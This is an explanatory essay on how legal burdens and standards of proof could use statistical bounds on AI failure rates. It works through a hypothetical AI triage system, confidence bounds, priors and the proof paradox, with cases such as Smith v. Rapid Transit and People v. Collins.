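# How legal standards of proof could absorb probabilistic assurances about AI behavior

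## Legal proof and statistical assurance: the basic terms

A statistical assurance about an AI system is a statement of how often the system fails, with a measure of how reliable the method behind that statement is. A typical assurance is that, with 95% confidence, the system fails in at most 1 case in 1,000. Developers and auditors produce these assurances by testing a system many times or by proving something about it mathematically. Courts and regulators instead decide whether a party has proved a disputed fact, whether a product was defective, or whether a risk is acceptable.

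There is a practical need to connect legal proof with statistical assurance. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, but Levy (2026) points out in *Bounding the Black Box* that developers have no established method for producing the quantitative evidence for it. Levy proposes that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test would then put an upper limit on the system's true failure rate.

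Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI triage system to determine, from arriving patients' symptoms, who must see a doctor at once. The developer first tests it on 3,000 randomly drawn patients, and it misses no emergencies. The hospital puts it into service. Some months later, a man the system ranked as non-urgent has a heart attack in the waiting room and sues the developer.

### Burden and standard of proof

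In the Anglo-American legal tradition, a claim consists of elements, the facts that must all be present for the claim to succeed. The patient might have to establish that the system was defective and that the defect caused his injury. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence falls short. It usually lies on whoever brings the claim, though not for every issue. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about overtime pay, the employer had to prove that its sales staff were exempt.

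A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how strongly the evidence must support a fact. Most civil cases require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the fact is more likely than not; English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities. The U.S. Supreme Court defended this default by saying that it lets both sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". American courts use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for decisions such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital or taking away a person's citizenship. Criminal courts require the highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Scholars disagree about whether any of these standards amounts to a numerical probability.

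The standard usually stays the same whatever the stakes. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, notes that a civil court applies the same standard to a dispute over an overgrown garden hedge as to the removal of a child from its family. A fact counts as proved once the party with the burden has met the standard, but it may still be false, as Pardo (2025) stresses in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*. Pardo also points out that the standard applies to each element. Overwhelming evidence of a defect would not help the patient without evidence that the defect injured him.

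### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

The fact-finder, either a jury or a judge sitting without one, decides what happened. If the developer offers the 3,000-patient test at a jury trial, the judge must first rule on its admissibility, meaning whether the jury may hear about it. The test must be relevant, which under the US federal rules means that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that an exclusionary rule can still keep out relevant evidence. The best-known is the rule against hearsay, which generally stops a witness from repeating what an absent person said in order to prove that it was true.

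Once the court admits the test into evidence, the fact-finder decides how much weight to give it. A juror might give it a good deal of weight after learning that the developer selected the patients at random, and much less after learning that nobody checked what happened to the patients the system sent to wait.

Sufficiency is whether all the admitted evidence, taken together, could meet the standard of proof. American judges ask whether a reasonable jury could find the fact to the required standard on that evidence. If it could not, the judge will generally end the case, before trial or even after a verdict. So a judge may admit the developer's test, and the jury may take it seriously, even if it would never be enough by itself.

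Courts themselves have confused these questions. Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, recalls in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated the admissibility requirements for expert testimony as questions of weight. In effect, they left juries to decide what judges should have screened. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has expressly required the party offering an expert to show the judge, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the testimony meets those requirements.

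### What a clean test of 3,000 patients establishes

The central statistical quantity is the failure rate, the share of cases in a stated population in which a system does what it must not do. Here the population is the patients who arrive at the hospital, and a failure is a missed emergency. Nobody can observe this rate directly. The developer has only a sample, the 3,000 patients in the test, and the rate measured in that sample is zero. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) also distinguishes a model's measured error rate from its true one. It connects this distinction to American law, where courts ask whether an expert's method has a known or potential error rate, and it presents an upper bound on the true rate as one way to supply it.

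The true miss rate can be above zero even when the measured rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that one randomly drawn patient passes through without a miss is 1 − p, and the chance that all 3,000 do so is (1 − p)^3000, provided the draws are independent. That chance is about 0.25% if the true rate is 1 in 500, and about 74% if it is 1 in 10,000. A clean test is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate and hardly any evidence against the lower one.

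The usual convention is to draw the line where a clean test would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

The result, just under 0.1% or about 1 patient in 1,000, is the upper bound, and the 95% is the confidence level. A developer who wanted 99% confidence from the same 3,000 patients would have to accept a higher bound, about 1 in 650. A single miss during the test would also have raised the bound.

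After n clean trials, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever they read of an operation with no complications. Drug researchers also use it to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that 1,250 patients without a liver problem would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.

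The same arithmetic applies to assurances about AI. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100, while 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 and 1 in 10,000 nearly 30,000. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate requires about ten times as many trials, and more if any of them fail.

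The words "drawn from a stated population" matter because the choice of population changes the bound. The bound of 1 in 1,000 is a share of all arriving patients, most of whom have no emergency for the system to miss. If 150 of the 3,000 did have one, the system had only 150 chances to make the mistake, and the same calculation bounds the share of emergencies missed at about 2%. Both figures are correct, but the patient's lawyer will prefer the second.

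The count of zero also means little unless someone looked carefully for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they draw conclusions from its absence. In the hospital, somebody had to follow up the patients whom the system ranked as non-urgent, because otherwise a patient with a missed emergency could have gone home without being counted.

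Finally, the bound applies only to the mix of cases from which the developer drew the sample. The mix that a system meets in actual use, called its operating distribution, can be different, for instance if the hospital tested in summer and a flu epidemic arrives in winter. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases where AI models translated plain-language descriptions into an engineering language. It puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for cases drawn from the mixture evaluated.

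### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The triage test yields a failure rate of at most 0.1% and a confidence level of 95%. The outcome of the trial will depend on a third quantity, the fact-finder's degree of belief in a disputed fact.

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the 0.1% bound on the system's failure rate. If many developers tested many systems in this way and each calculated a bound, at least 95% of those bounds would be true. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system fails in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. The 5% in the equation is the chance of a clean test given a certain failure rate, not the chance of that failure rate given a clean test.

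Lawyers know this mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of blood from a crime scene that matches the defendant's, when an unrelated person would have a 5% chance of matching. The fallacy is to conclude that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. If the other evidence made the defendant only 1% likely to be the source, the match raises that probability to about 17%.

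Getting from the triage test to a probability about the triage system also requires a starting opinion, and Kaur sets out how a clean result should change it. Suppose the only possible failure rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean run of 3,000 is about four and a half times as likely under the lower rate. Someone who began with no preference between the two should now be about 82% sure of the lower rate. Someone who began with odds of nine to one on the higher rate should be only about 33% sure of the lower, even though the test and the 95% on the certificate are the same.

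The jury may instead have to decide whether this patient already showed signs of a heart attack when the system ranked him. He either did or did not, on that one occasion, so most scholars who apply probability to trials treat the probability of such a fact as a degree of belief based on the evidence, not as a frequency. That probability depends on all the evidence in the case, including the patient's records, the system's logs and the nurse's testimony, and the test is at most one item among them. Some writers use 0.95 to represent the criminal standard of proof, but this is a different quantity from a 95% confidence level.

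### Output of an AI system and evidence about one

Much of the current debate about AI in court concerns the output of AI systems, offered to prove something else. For example, a prosecutor may use a facial recognition match to show who was at the scene. In the patient's lawsuit, the AI system's own behavior is in dispute, and the evidence is about the system. Evidence of this kind includes test results, error logs, certificates and statistical assurances.

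The rules on AI output are further along. In the United States, an expert who relies on an AI tool must already show that the tool is reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees the gap in testimony by non-experts, since no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling the court that ChatGPT identified the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The federal advisory committee drafted a new Rule 707 to subject such output to the reliability requirements for experts. After mixed public comments, it revised the draft in May 2026 and held it back for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. Ontario is moving ahead. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported in early November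 that the province's draft civil rules cover AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the text was due that month.

These rules matter for assurances because anyone who offers AI output must use evidence about the system to show that it is reliable. According to Furman, some commenters on Rule 707 argued that unbiased validation tests could show reliability without an expert. The revised draft moves only slightly toward their position. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but lets the court rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

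### The legal questions

An assurance about the triage system could bear on at least four legal questions, and it fits some of them much better than others.

Whether the system is safe enough is mainly a question for a regulator. A bound on the failure rate is well suited to answering it, if someone has set a limit to compare the bound with. Levy calls setting that limit a normative act, and testing cannot determine what the limit should be.

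Whether the developer was careful depends on its conduct, so the testing itself is evidence, apart from the figure it produced. A court can ask whether a careful developer would have tested more patients or different ones, or followed them up for longer.

The bound is a rate for everyone who comes into the waiting room, but the fact-finder has to decide whether the system failed for one man on this occasion. How far a fact-finder may reason from such a rate to a single case is among the most disputed problems in the theory of evidence.

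Whether the failure caused the harm is another question, since the patient might have suffered the same damage even if a doctor had seen him at once. Cardiologists would have to judge that, and the results from the 3,000 patients in the test are not relevant to it.

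## What a standard of proof measures

If a standard of proof were a number, a court could compare it with the probability that the patient's claim is true, and the developer could work out in advance how much testing to do. Many judges have named a number when researchers asked. But when a trial judge in Nevada gave a jury a number, the state's supreme court overturned the conviction.

### The standards in words and percentages

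Lawyers agree that preponderance of the evidence means "more likely than not". Clear and convincing evidence, which American courts require for many fraud claims and for the termination of parental rights, lies somewhere above that. There is no agreed paraphrase for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges have equated it with "moral certainty", with an "abiding conviction", and with proof that a reasonable person would act on without hesitation in their most important personal affairs. In 1944 a law professor, McBaine, suggested telling jurors to find what has probably, highly probably, or almost certainly happened, depending on the case. Courts did not adopt his suggestion (McCauliff 1982, *Burdens of Proof*).

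A federal trial court in New York put percentages on the standards of proof in *United States v. Fatico* (1978). Daniel Fatico had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case, and prosecutors wanted a longer sentence because, they alleged, he belonged to the Gambino crime family. Judge Weinstein had to decide how strongly they must prove it. He put preponderance at just over 50%, clear and convincing evidence above 70%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 95% or more. For Fatico's membership he chose a stricter version of clear and convincing evidence, which he put above 80%, and found that the government had met it.

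Weinstein also polled the judges of his district. All ten put preponderance at 51% or less, but the nine who gave a figure for reasonable doubt chose values from 76% to 95%. One put reasonable doubt at 85% and the stricter of the two intermediate standards at 90%, although the law treats reasonable doubt as the higher standard.

Simon and Mahan asked state and federal judges to translate standards of proof into probabilities, and put similar questions to jurors and students (*Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, 1971). McCauliff wrote to every federal judge and got usable figures from about 170. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reviewed this work and added a survey of 124 trial judges.

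| Who gave the figures | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, 1971 (average) | 61% | – | 89% |
| Jurors, 1971 (average) | 73% | – | 79% |
| Ten New York judges, 1978 (range) | just over 50% to 51% | 60% to 75% | 76% to 95% |
| Federal judges, 1982 (average) | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Trial judges, 2016 (average) | 54% | 73% | 90% |

The judges' averages for reasonable doubt have barely changed in decades, but individual judges disagreed a good deal. Twenty-one of McCauliff's judges answered 100%. The jurors' row is more troubling because it puts the civil and criminal standards only six points apart, though it comes from just 69 people in one Illinois county. English judges tell juries to convict only if they are "sure", but people disagree about how certain that requires them to be. In earlier research by Michael Zander, summarized in New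 Law Journal's *How sure is 'sure'?*, around half of the public wanted 100% certainty before convicting.

### Why courts refuse to fix a number

In the Nevada case, *McCullough v. State* (1983), the trial judge gave jurors a scale from zero to ten, with the civil standard just over five and reasonable doubt at about seven and a half. The Supreme Court of Nevada called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and held that the jurors might have thought a 75% chance of guilt was enough. The judge had also departed from the state's statutory definition, which counted against the verdict too. Two years later, in *Commonwealth v. Sullivan* (1985), the Massachusetts Appeals Court used almost the same words about an instruction that placed the standard "above fifty percent".

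Some courts will not define "reasonable doubt" even in words, and Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) collect rulings that take this position. In the murder trial behind *People v. Downs* (2014), an Illinois case, jurors asked the judge what reasonable doubt meant and suggested 80%, 70% or 60%. The judge replied that it was the jurors' duty to define it, and they convicted the defendant.

The Nevada court worried that a number would confuse jurors and lower the standard. Whether it lowers the standard depends on which number the judge picks, and some evidence suggests that numbers don't confuse jurors. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes an experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) in which students decided mock trials. Changing the verbal definition of the standard made no difference to their verdicts, but they acquitted more often as the threshold rose from 51% to 71% to 91%. This shows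 that the students understood the numerical instruction, although they risked nothing by being wrong.

In *In re As.H.* (2004), also recounted in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the only evidence against a juvenile accused of robbery came from the victim, who put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority of a District of Columbia appeal court compared this with Simon and Mahan's survey figures and held the evidence insufficient. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". The comparison is flawed because the victim was reporting how sure she felt, whereas the surveyed judges were describing how sure a fact-finder must be after weighing everything, including how often witnesses who feel that sure are right.

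### A threshold from the cost of mistakes

Instead of asking judges for the number, some scholars have tried to derive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the approach to articles of the late 1960s, Kaplan's (1968) among them. Let P be the probability, on all the evidence, that the defendant is liable or guilty. Let C1 be the cost of a wrong finding against the defendant, and C2 the cost of wrongly letting the defendant off. A finding against the defendant is a mistake with probability 1 − P, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C1. A finding for the defendant has an expected cost of P × C2. The court should find against the defendant when that is the cheaper course:

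(1 − P) × C1 < P × C2

P > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. That fits an ordinary suit for money. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court wrote, in a passage Weinstein quoted, that a wrong verdict for one side in such a suit is generally no more serious than a wrong verdict for the other. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The jurist William Blackstone made that ten-to-one ratio famous in the eighteenth century. The surveyed judges' average of 90% would imply a ratio of nine to one.

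The number of guilty people acquitted for each innocent person convicted depends on how strong the cases that reach court are, so applying the formula does not guarantee a ratio of ten to one. Suppose 1,000 defendants come to trial and the evidence makes each of them 95% likely to be guilty. A threshold of 0.91 convicts them all, including about 50 who are innocent, and acquits no guilty people. A threshold of 0.5, however, minimizes the expected number of wrong decisions whatever the mix of cases.

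Ross objects to the whole approach because a threshold that depends on costs should move when the costs do. If murderers reoffended often and long sentences deterred murder well, wrongful acquittals for murder would be very costly, C2 would rise, and the formula could require weaker proof for murder than for petty theft, which Ross finds perverse. He would let a harsher punishment raise the standard, but he would not let the danger of freeing the guilty lower it, because a criminal court decides whether to blame someone for a past act and does not predict future ones. In the triage case, the formula would likewise set different thresholds for a claim that might drive a useful system out of every hospital and a claim over one man's damages, although civil courts apply the same standard to both.

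### Probability or the better explanation

Legal probabilists, a minority among legal scholars, hold that a standard of proof is fundamentally a threshold of this kind, even if no judge mentions it to a jury. They use the threshold to analyze how a legal system divides its mistakes between the parties.

In 1971, the law professor Laurence Tribe made the best-known attack on using numbers at trial. He feared that jurors, impressed by formulas and "the precision of decimal points", would come to see their task as mechanical and forget that they were there to use human judgment. He also objected, in McCauliff's summary, to putting numbers in criminal jury instructions, because a jury told to accept a stated risk of error would knowingly punish someone despite a doubt it had measured, and would in time settle for weaker proof. Tribe thought jurors should convict only when they have no doubts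 left except fanciful ones.

Weinstein rejected a standard of 100%, arguing, like the legal scholar Richard Posner, that a court that insisted on never convicting an innocent person could never convict anyone. This does not fully answer Tribe's argument, which concerns what a court should tell the juror. A juror can feel no real doubt about a defendant while an outside observer knows that some verdicts reached in that state of mind are wrong. A probabilist could therefore accept Tribe's argument and still use the threshold to study the system from outside.

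Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo offer a rival account of the standards, called relative plausibility. As Pardo describes it, the parties to a trial put forward competing explanations of the evidence, and the fact-finder chooses among them or, occasionally, constructs another. The best available explanation wins under the preponderance standard, but under the criminal standard a plausible innocent explanation can raise a reasonable doubt even if the prosecution's is better. Judges ruling on whether the evidence is sufficient consider whether an explanation is consistent with the evidence, whether support for an important part of it is missing, and how well it fits what people know about the world. Pardo thinks this account describes what American courts do, and that objective probabilities for disputed facts are a fantasy.

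The accounts can give different verdicts. *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) quotes an example from Pardo's earlier work in which a jury finds the plaintiff's story 0.4 likely and the defendant's 0.2. The plaintiff loses if the threshold is 0.5. Pardo thinks the plaintiff should win, because otherwise plaintiffs would bear the risk of every possibility nobody has thought of. Edward Cheng reached a similar result in 2012 while keeping the probabilities. Under his ratio test, the fact-finder finds for the party whose story is more probable, so the plaintiff wins by 0.4 to 0.2.

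Hunt and Mostyn reply with *The Popi M* (1985), a case about a sunken ship. The owners' main explanation was a collision with an unidentified submarine. This appears to have been the best explanation for the loss, but it was improbable, and the House of Lords held that the owners had not proved it. The court said a judge must be satisfied that an event is more likely to have occurred than not. Allen and Pardo treat the case as an outlier, but it does show a weakness in any purely comparative test, because the best available explanation can still be improbable.

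### Two elements at 0.7

Suppose the fact-finder assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of two claims: that the triage system was defective, and that prompt treatment would have prevented the man's injury. Courts apply the standard to each element separately, so the patient has proved both. But if the two facts are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A probabilist who applied the threshold of 0.5 to the claim as a whole would have to reject it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this conjunction problem in 1977, and it has been a standard objection to legal probabilism since.

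Cheng answers it by splitting the developer's side into the three ways the claim could fail. Either the system was defective but treatment would not have helped (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), treatment would have helped but the system was sound (also 0.21), or the system was sound and treatment would not have helped (0.09). The patient's account, at 0.49, is more probable than any of these. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that the developer can simply deny the claim, which has a 0.51 probability of being false, without picking one of the three. Cheng's test can also strongly favor the patient. If each element has a probability of 0.51, the patient's account has a probability of about 0.26 and its strongest rival about 0.25, so the patient would win even though the fact-finder thought it 74% likely that some part of that account was untrue.

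Under relative plausibility, the fact-finder compares the parties' whole stories instead of multiplying probabilities. The patient's story is that a defective system delayed treatment that would have saved him. The outcome then depends largely on how many stories the developer may tell at once. Allen and Pardo allow a party to argue alternatives, and a developer who argues "either the system was sound or the delay made no difference" again has the full 0.51 on its side. Probabilists can respond by judging the claim as a whole and accepting that 0.49 is not enough, but they then give up the rule that proving each element proves the claim. None of the three accounts removes the problem without a drawback.

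### The English dispute over percentages

The same multiplication came up in the English family case *Re D* (2014), where Mr Justice Mostyn had to decide whether a mother had deliberately turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen supply. A student nurse might have turned it off by accident, or it might never have been off. As an illustration, Mostyn put the probability that it had been off at 55%. The local authority's lawyer wanted him to settle that point first. Under English law, a fact found on the balance of probabilities is then treated as certain, so the remaining 45% would have dropped out of the case. If he then thought it 60% likely that the student nurse had turned it off and 40% likely that the mother had, he would have had to conclude that the student nurse did it. The full calculation, which keeps the 45%, gives a probability of 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 for the student nurse,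 0.22 for the mother, and 0.45 for the possibility that nobody touched the supply.

Mr Justice Francis reasoned similarly in *Re L* (2017), about a ten-year-old girl who died by strangulation. He put the probability of suicide at about 10%, and of accident and an act by a family member at about 45% each, and held that the local authority had not proved its case. The Court of Appeal, in *Re A* (2018), said that he had erred, partly through a "pseudo-mathematical" approach. It relied on an earlier judgment by Lord Justice Toulson, who accepted percentages for future events and for averages such as the effect of smoking on cancer rates, but not for past events. He wrote that something has either happened or it has not, and that a judge should ask whether the case for believing that it happened is more compelling than the case for not believing it.

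Hunt, a statistician, and Mostyn, whose own reasoning was at stake, answered with the example of a coin that has landed but is hidden under somebody's hand. It is already heads or tails, but an observer should still give heads a probability of 0.5. That seems a sufficient reply to the argument that past events have no probabilities. It doesn't settle whether a judge can derive a figure of 45% from conflicting testimony, and Francis himself had warned that nobody should regard his figures as accurate. The two sides also differ less in practice than their language suggests. Under Toulson's test, a judge weighs the reasons to believe that an event happened against all the reasons not to, which is close to deciding whether its probability exceeds one half. In the triage case, an English judge who followed *Re A* could presumably accept the system's failure rate, which is the kind of average Toulson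 allowed, but not an expert's percentage for whether the system failed this particular man.

### From a 95% bound to a probability

A number can be compared with a standard of proof only if it is the probability of the disputed fact. Casey and Niblett's *Problems with Probability* illustrates why. Suppose image-recognition software finds it 80% likely that a speeding car in a grainy picture belonged to a certain driver. A judge may reasonably treat anything above 50% as proof of that fact. Now suppose the software instead predicts that courts would hold the driver's company liable in 80 out of 100 such cases. Applying the 50% rule to that prediction would turn every 80% claim into a certain win and every 20% claim into a certain loss, which would change the law and the terms on which people settle.

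The 95% on the triage developer's certificate describes the testing procedure, and the probability that the system itself is good can be far lower. Suppose that developers submit only two kinds of triage system. Good ones miss an emergency in 0.05% of arriving patients and bad ones in 0.2%. The certificate puts the rate below 0.1%, which is true of every good system and false of every bad one. The chances of getting through 3,000 patients without a miss are:

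Good system: (1 − 0.0005)^3000 ≈ 0.223

Bad system: (1 − 0.002)^3000 ≈ 0.0025

A clean test is therefore about 90 times as probable from a good system as from a bad one. Suppose developers submit 10,000 systems. If half are bad, about 12 bad systems and 1,115 good ones will pass without a miss, so a system that passes has about a 1% chance of being bad. If 99% are bad, about 24 bad systems and 22 good ones will pass, and the chance rises to about 52%, even though the certificates are identical in both cases.

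The statistical procedure is still valid in the second situation. Most of the bad systems miss some emergencies during testing and receive higher bounds, which are nearly always correct. Over all 10,000 systems, about 98% of the bounds are correct, more than the 95% that the procedure guarantees. The incorrect bounds are concentrated among the best results, which developers will want to show a court.

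### Who chooses the prior

Somebody has to supply the prior probability, which is the share of bad systems before testing. The developer's expert might propose 50% because there are two possibilities and no reason to favor either. But that figure depends on how the expert divides the possibilities, and with one good kind of system and two bad kinds, the same reasoning gives two thirds. The patient's expert might use the record of other triage systems on the market. This has a better factual basis, but it judges a careful developer by its competitors' products. Scholars have objected to priors drawn from a defendant's demographic group for much the same reason. The objection is weaker when the group consists of commercial software, though a developer could still fairly complain about losing a case it would have won with the same system if its competitors' products had been better.

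The statistician can speak most confidently about the ratio of 90, which follows from the test and the two assumed failure rates. The prior probability depends on the other evidence, which the fact-finder has to weigh. An expert can help by showing how the answer changes over a range of priors, as Finkelstein and Fairley suggested for trials in 1970.

In a civil claim, the patient has to prove that the system was bad. After a clean test, the probability that it was bad exceeds 0.5 only if the fact-finder would have been about 99% sure without the test. To reach that level, he will need evidence about this system, such as error logs or other missed emergencies. If the law instead required the developer to prove that its system was good, the clean test would be enough unless about 99% of such systems were bad. When nobody knows how likely such a system was to be bad before the test, the party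 with the burden of proof bears most of the consequences of that uncertainty.

In a criminal prosecution of the developer, the presumption of innocence requires a low starting probability of guilt, although nobody has established how low. The prosecution would need a starting probability of about 99.9% to reach 0.91 after a clean test, and no reading of the presumption allows that. Prosecutors might instead rely on the certificate, for instance against a nurse who overrode a system they say was reliable. They would then have to show that no more than about 90% of submitted systems are bad to raise the probability that the system was good to 0.91.

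## Whether a failure rate can prove what happened in one case

Courts often refuse to treat a rate as proof of what happened on one occasion, even when it makes the disputed fact more likely than not. Scholars use the term "bare statistical evidence" for evidence that gives a rate for a group and nothing specific to the case. The triage system's failure rate is bare statistical evidence if either side offers it alone to show how the system handled one man.

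### The blue bus and the gatecrashers

Two invented cases dominate the debate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both. In Tribe's case, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is color-blind and the only witness. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest. Cohen's case, published in 1977, involves a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 have paid. The organizers, who issued no tickets, sue one spectator for the price of admission, and it is 50.1% likely that he did not pay.

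Both probabilities exceed the legal probabilists' threshold of one half, yet most people think the plaintiffs should lose. The puzzle is whether such figures are enough to prove a case, not whether a court may admit them as evidence. If the rodeo figure were enough, the organizers could win against all 1,000 spectators in turn, including the 499 who paid.

### Bare statistics in real cases

The blue bus hypothetical is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1945. At about one in the morning, a bus forced Smith's car into a parked one on Main Street in Winthrop. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit ran the only licensed bus line on that street, and its timetable had buses leaving at 12:45 and 1:15. The trial judge ordered a verdict for the company, and the higher court agreed because the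 bus could have been a private or chartered one. The court said the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favor Smith, but proof requires evidence that leads the fact-finder to actually believe the claim. Nobody had given the court a percentage, so the case is a weaker precedent against strong statistics than its fame suggests.

In *Krim v. Pcordercom Inc* (2005), the Fifth Circuit held that a very high percentage was not enough. Investors could sue over false statements in a share offering only if they owned shares from that offering. One investor had bought 3,000 shares from a pool in which 99.85% of the shares came from the offering, so he almost certainly owned some. The court rejected his claim, mainly because the statute protected a limited class of buyers and this calculation would have allowed nearly every buyer to sue. It also objected that the make-up of the pool was no evidence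 of which shares a specific person owned. In 2023 the US Supreme Court also required investors to trace their shares, a decision that, according to Coffee and Mitts (2025), took the remedy away from investors in practice.

Judge Weinstein, who had put percentages on the standards of proof in *Fatico*, was more willing to rely on statistics. Officers at a New York airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427 grams of heroin on his eighth trip. From the amounts found on 117 other couriers, a prosecution expert calculated a 99% probability that Shonubi had smuggled at least 2,090 grams on his seven earlier trips. Weinstein sentenced him for more than the 427 grams, but the appeals court overturned the sentence because it required evidence specific to Shonubi.

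The best-known criminal case is the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968). Someone pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail and a Black man with a beard and mustache who drove a yellow car. Janet and Malcolm Collins roughly fit the description. The prosecutor proposed a probability for each of six features, such as 1 in 10 for the yellow car and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted.

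The court overturned Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six probabilities. Multiplying them was valid only if the features were independent, but men with beards usually have mustaches too. The calculation also assumed that the witnesses had described the robbers correctly. Treating 1 in 12 million as the chance that the Collinses were innocent was another error, known as the prosecutor's fallacy. In an appendix, the court assumed the figure was correct and showed that if there were about 12 million couples in the area and at least one fitted the description, there was about a 41% chance that another did too.

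An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake about independence. Suppose a triage model misses 1 emergency in 100, and a second model that checks its work also misses 1 in 100. The pair will miss 1 in 10,000 only if their mistakes are independent. If the same unusual symptoms mislead both models, the pair could miss close to 1 in 100.

Courts have been most willing to accept statistics in DNA cases, even when the police found the suspect only by searching a database. In *People v. Nelson*, a California Supreme Court case, a 2002 search of about 184,000 profiles produced a match for a 1976 murder. Nelson objected that searching so many profiles makes a chance match more likely. If 1 person in a million has the profile, for example, a search of 100,000 people has about a 1 in 10 chance of producing a match even when the culprit is not in the database. Nelson's profile was so rare that a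 chance match remained extremely unlikely even after its probability was multiplied by 184,000, and the court let the jury hear how rare the profile was.

English courts allow a conviction on DNA evidence alone. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), a robber opened a woman's car door, and DNA on the handle matched the defendant's. The chance that an unrelated person would match was 1 in a billion, and nothing else linked the defendant to the crime. The Court of Appeal held that such a case can go to a jury, depending on facts such as whether the culprit certainly touched the object, how easily someone could have moved it, and whether the defendant has an innocent explanation.

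A DNA match still leaves some doubt about the source, even if only 1 in a billion men would match by chance. If any of 30 million men could have left the DNA, the expected number of other men who match is 0.03, and the probability that the defendant left it is about 1/1.03, or 97%. *Safety in Numbers* (Roth, 2010) proposes a minimum probability of 99.9% for convictions that rest on a database match alone. The match would reach 99.9% only if other evidence cut the pool to about a million men.

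### Why a high probability might not be enough

The philosopher Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, replaces the bus with a cab in a town with only two cab companies. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare reconstructs her argument and gives Red Cab 60% of the cabs. According to the handout, she holds that liability requires individualized evidence, and that evidence is individualized if it has a suitable causal connection with the disputed fact. A witness who reports a red cab plausibly does so because the cab was red. The crash didn't cause Red Cab's market share, and the market share didn't cause the crash in any ordinary sense, so market share alone cannot support liability.

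The witness's report, however, has this connection only if it is true. If the cab was green, something else caused the report. A court would therefore have to know the cab's color before it could classify the evidence. Requiring only a plausible connection, as the handout does, avoids this problem, but the court must then judge how likely the connection is, so the test still depends on probability.

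David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher start from a different idea, sensitivity. A verdict is sensitive if the court would not have reached it had it been false. If a red bus had hit Mrs. Brown, Blue Bus would still own 80% of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still find against the company. An eyewitness, however, would probably have reported a red bus. Ross points out in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that no false verdict can be sensitive. A court that believed several convincing witnesses who were all mistaken would therefore fail the test, although it seems to have done nothing wrong.

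Enoch and his co-authors value sensitivity mainly for its effect on incentives. If the rodeo organizers can win with the 50.1% figure, a spectator is liable whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, doubts that such rare cases have any real effect on how people behave. The argument is also weaker when the defendant is an AI developer, because a developer's own work largely determines how often its system fails, while a spectator cannot control how many other people sneak in.

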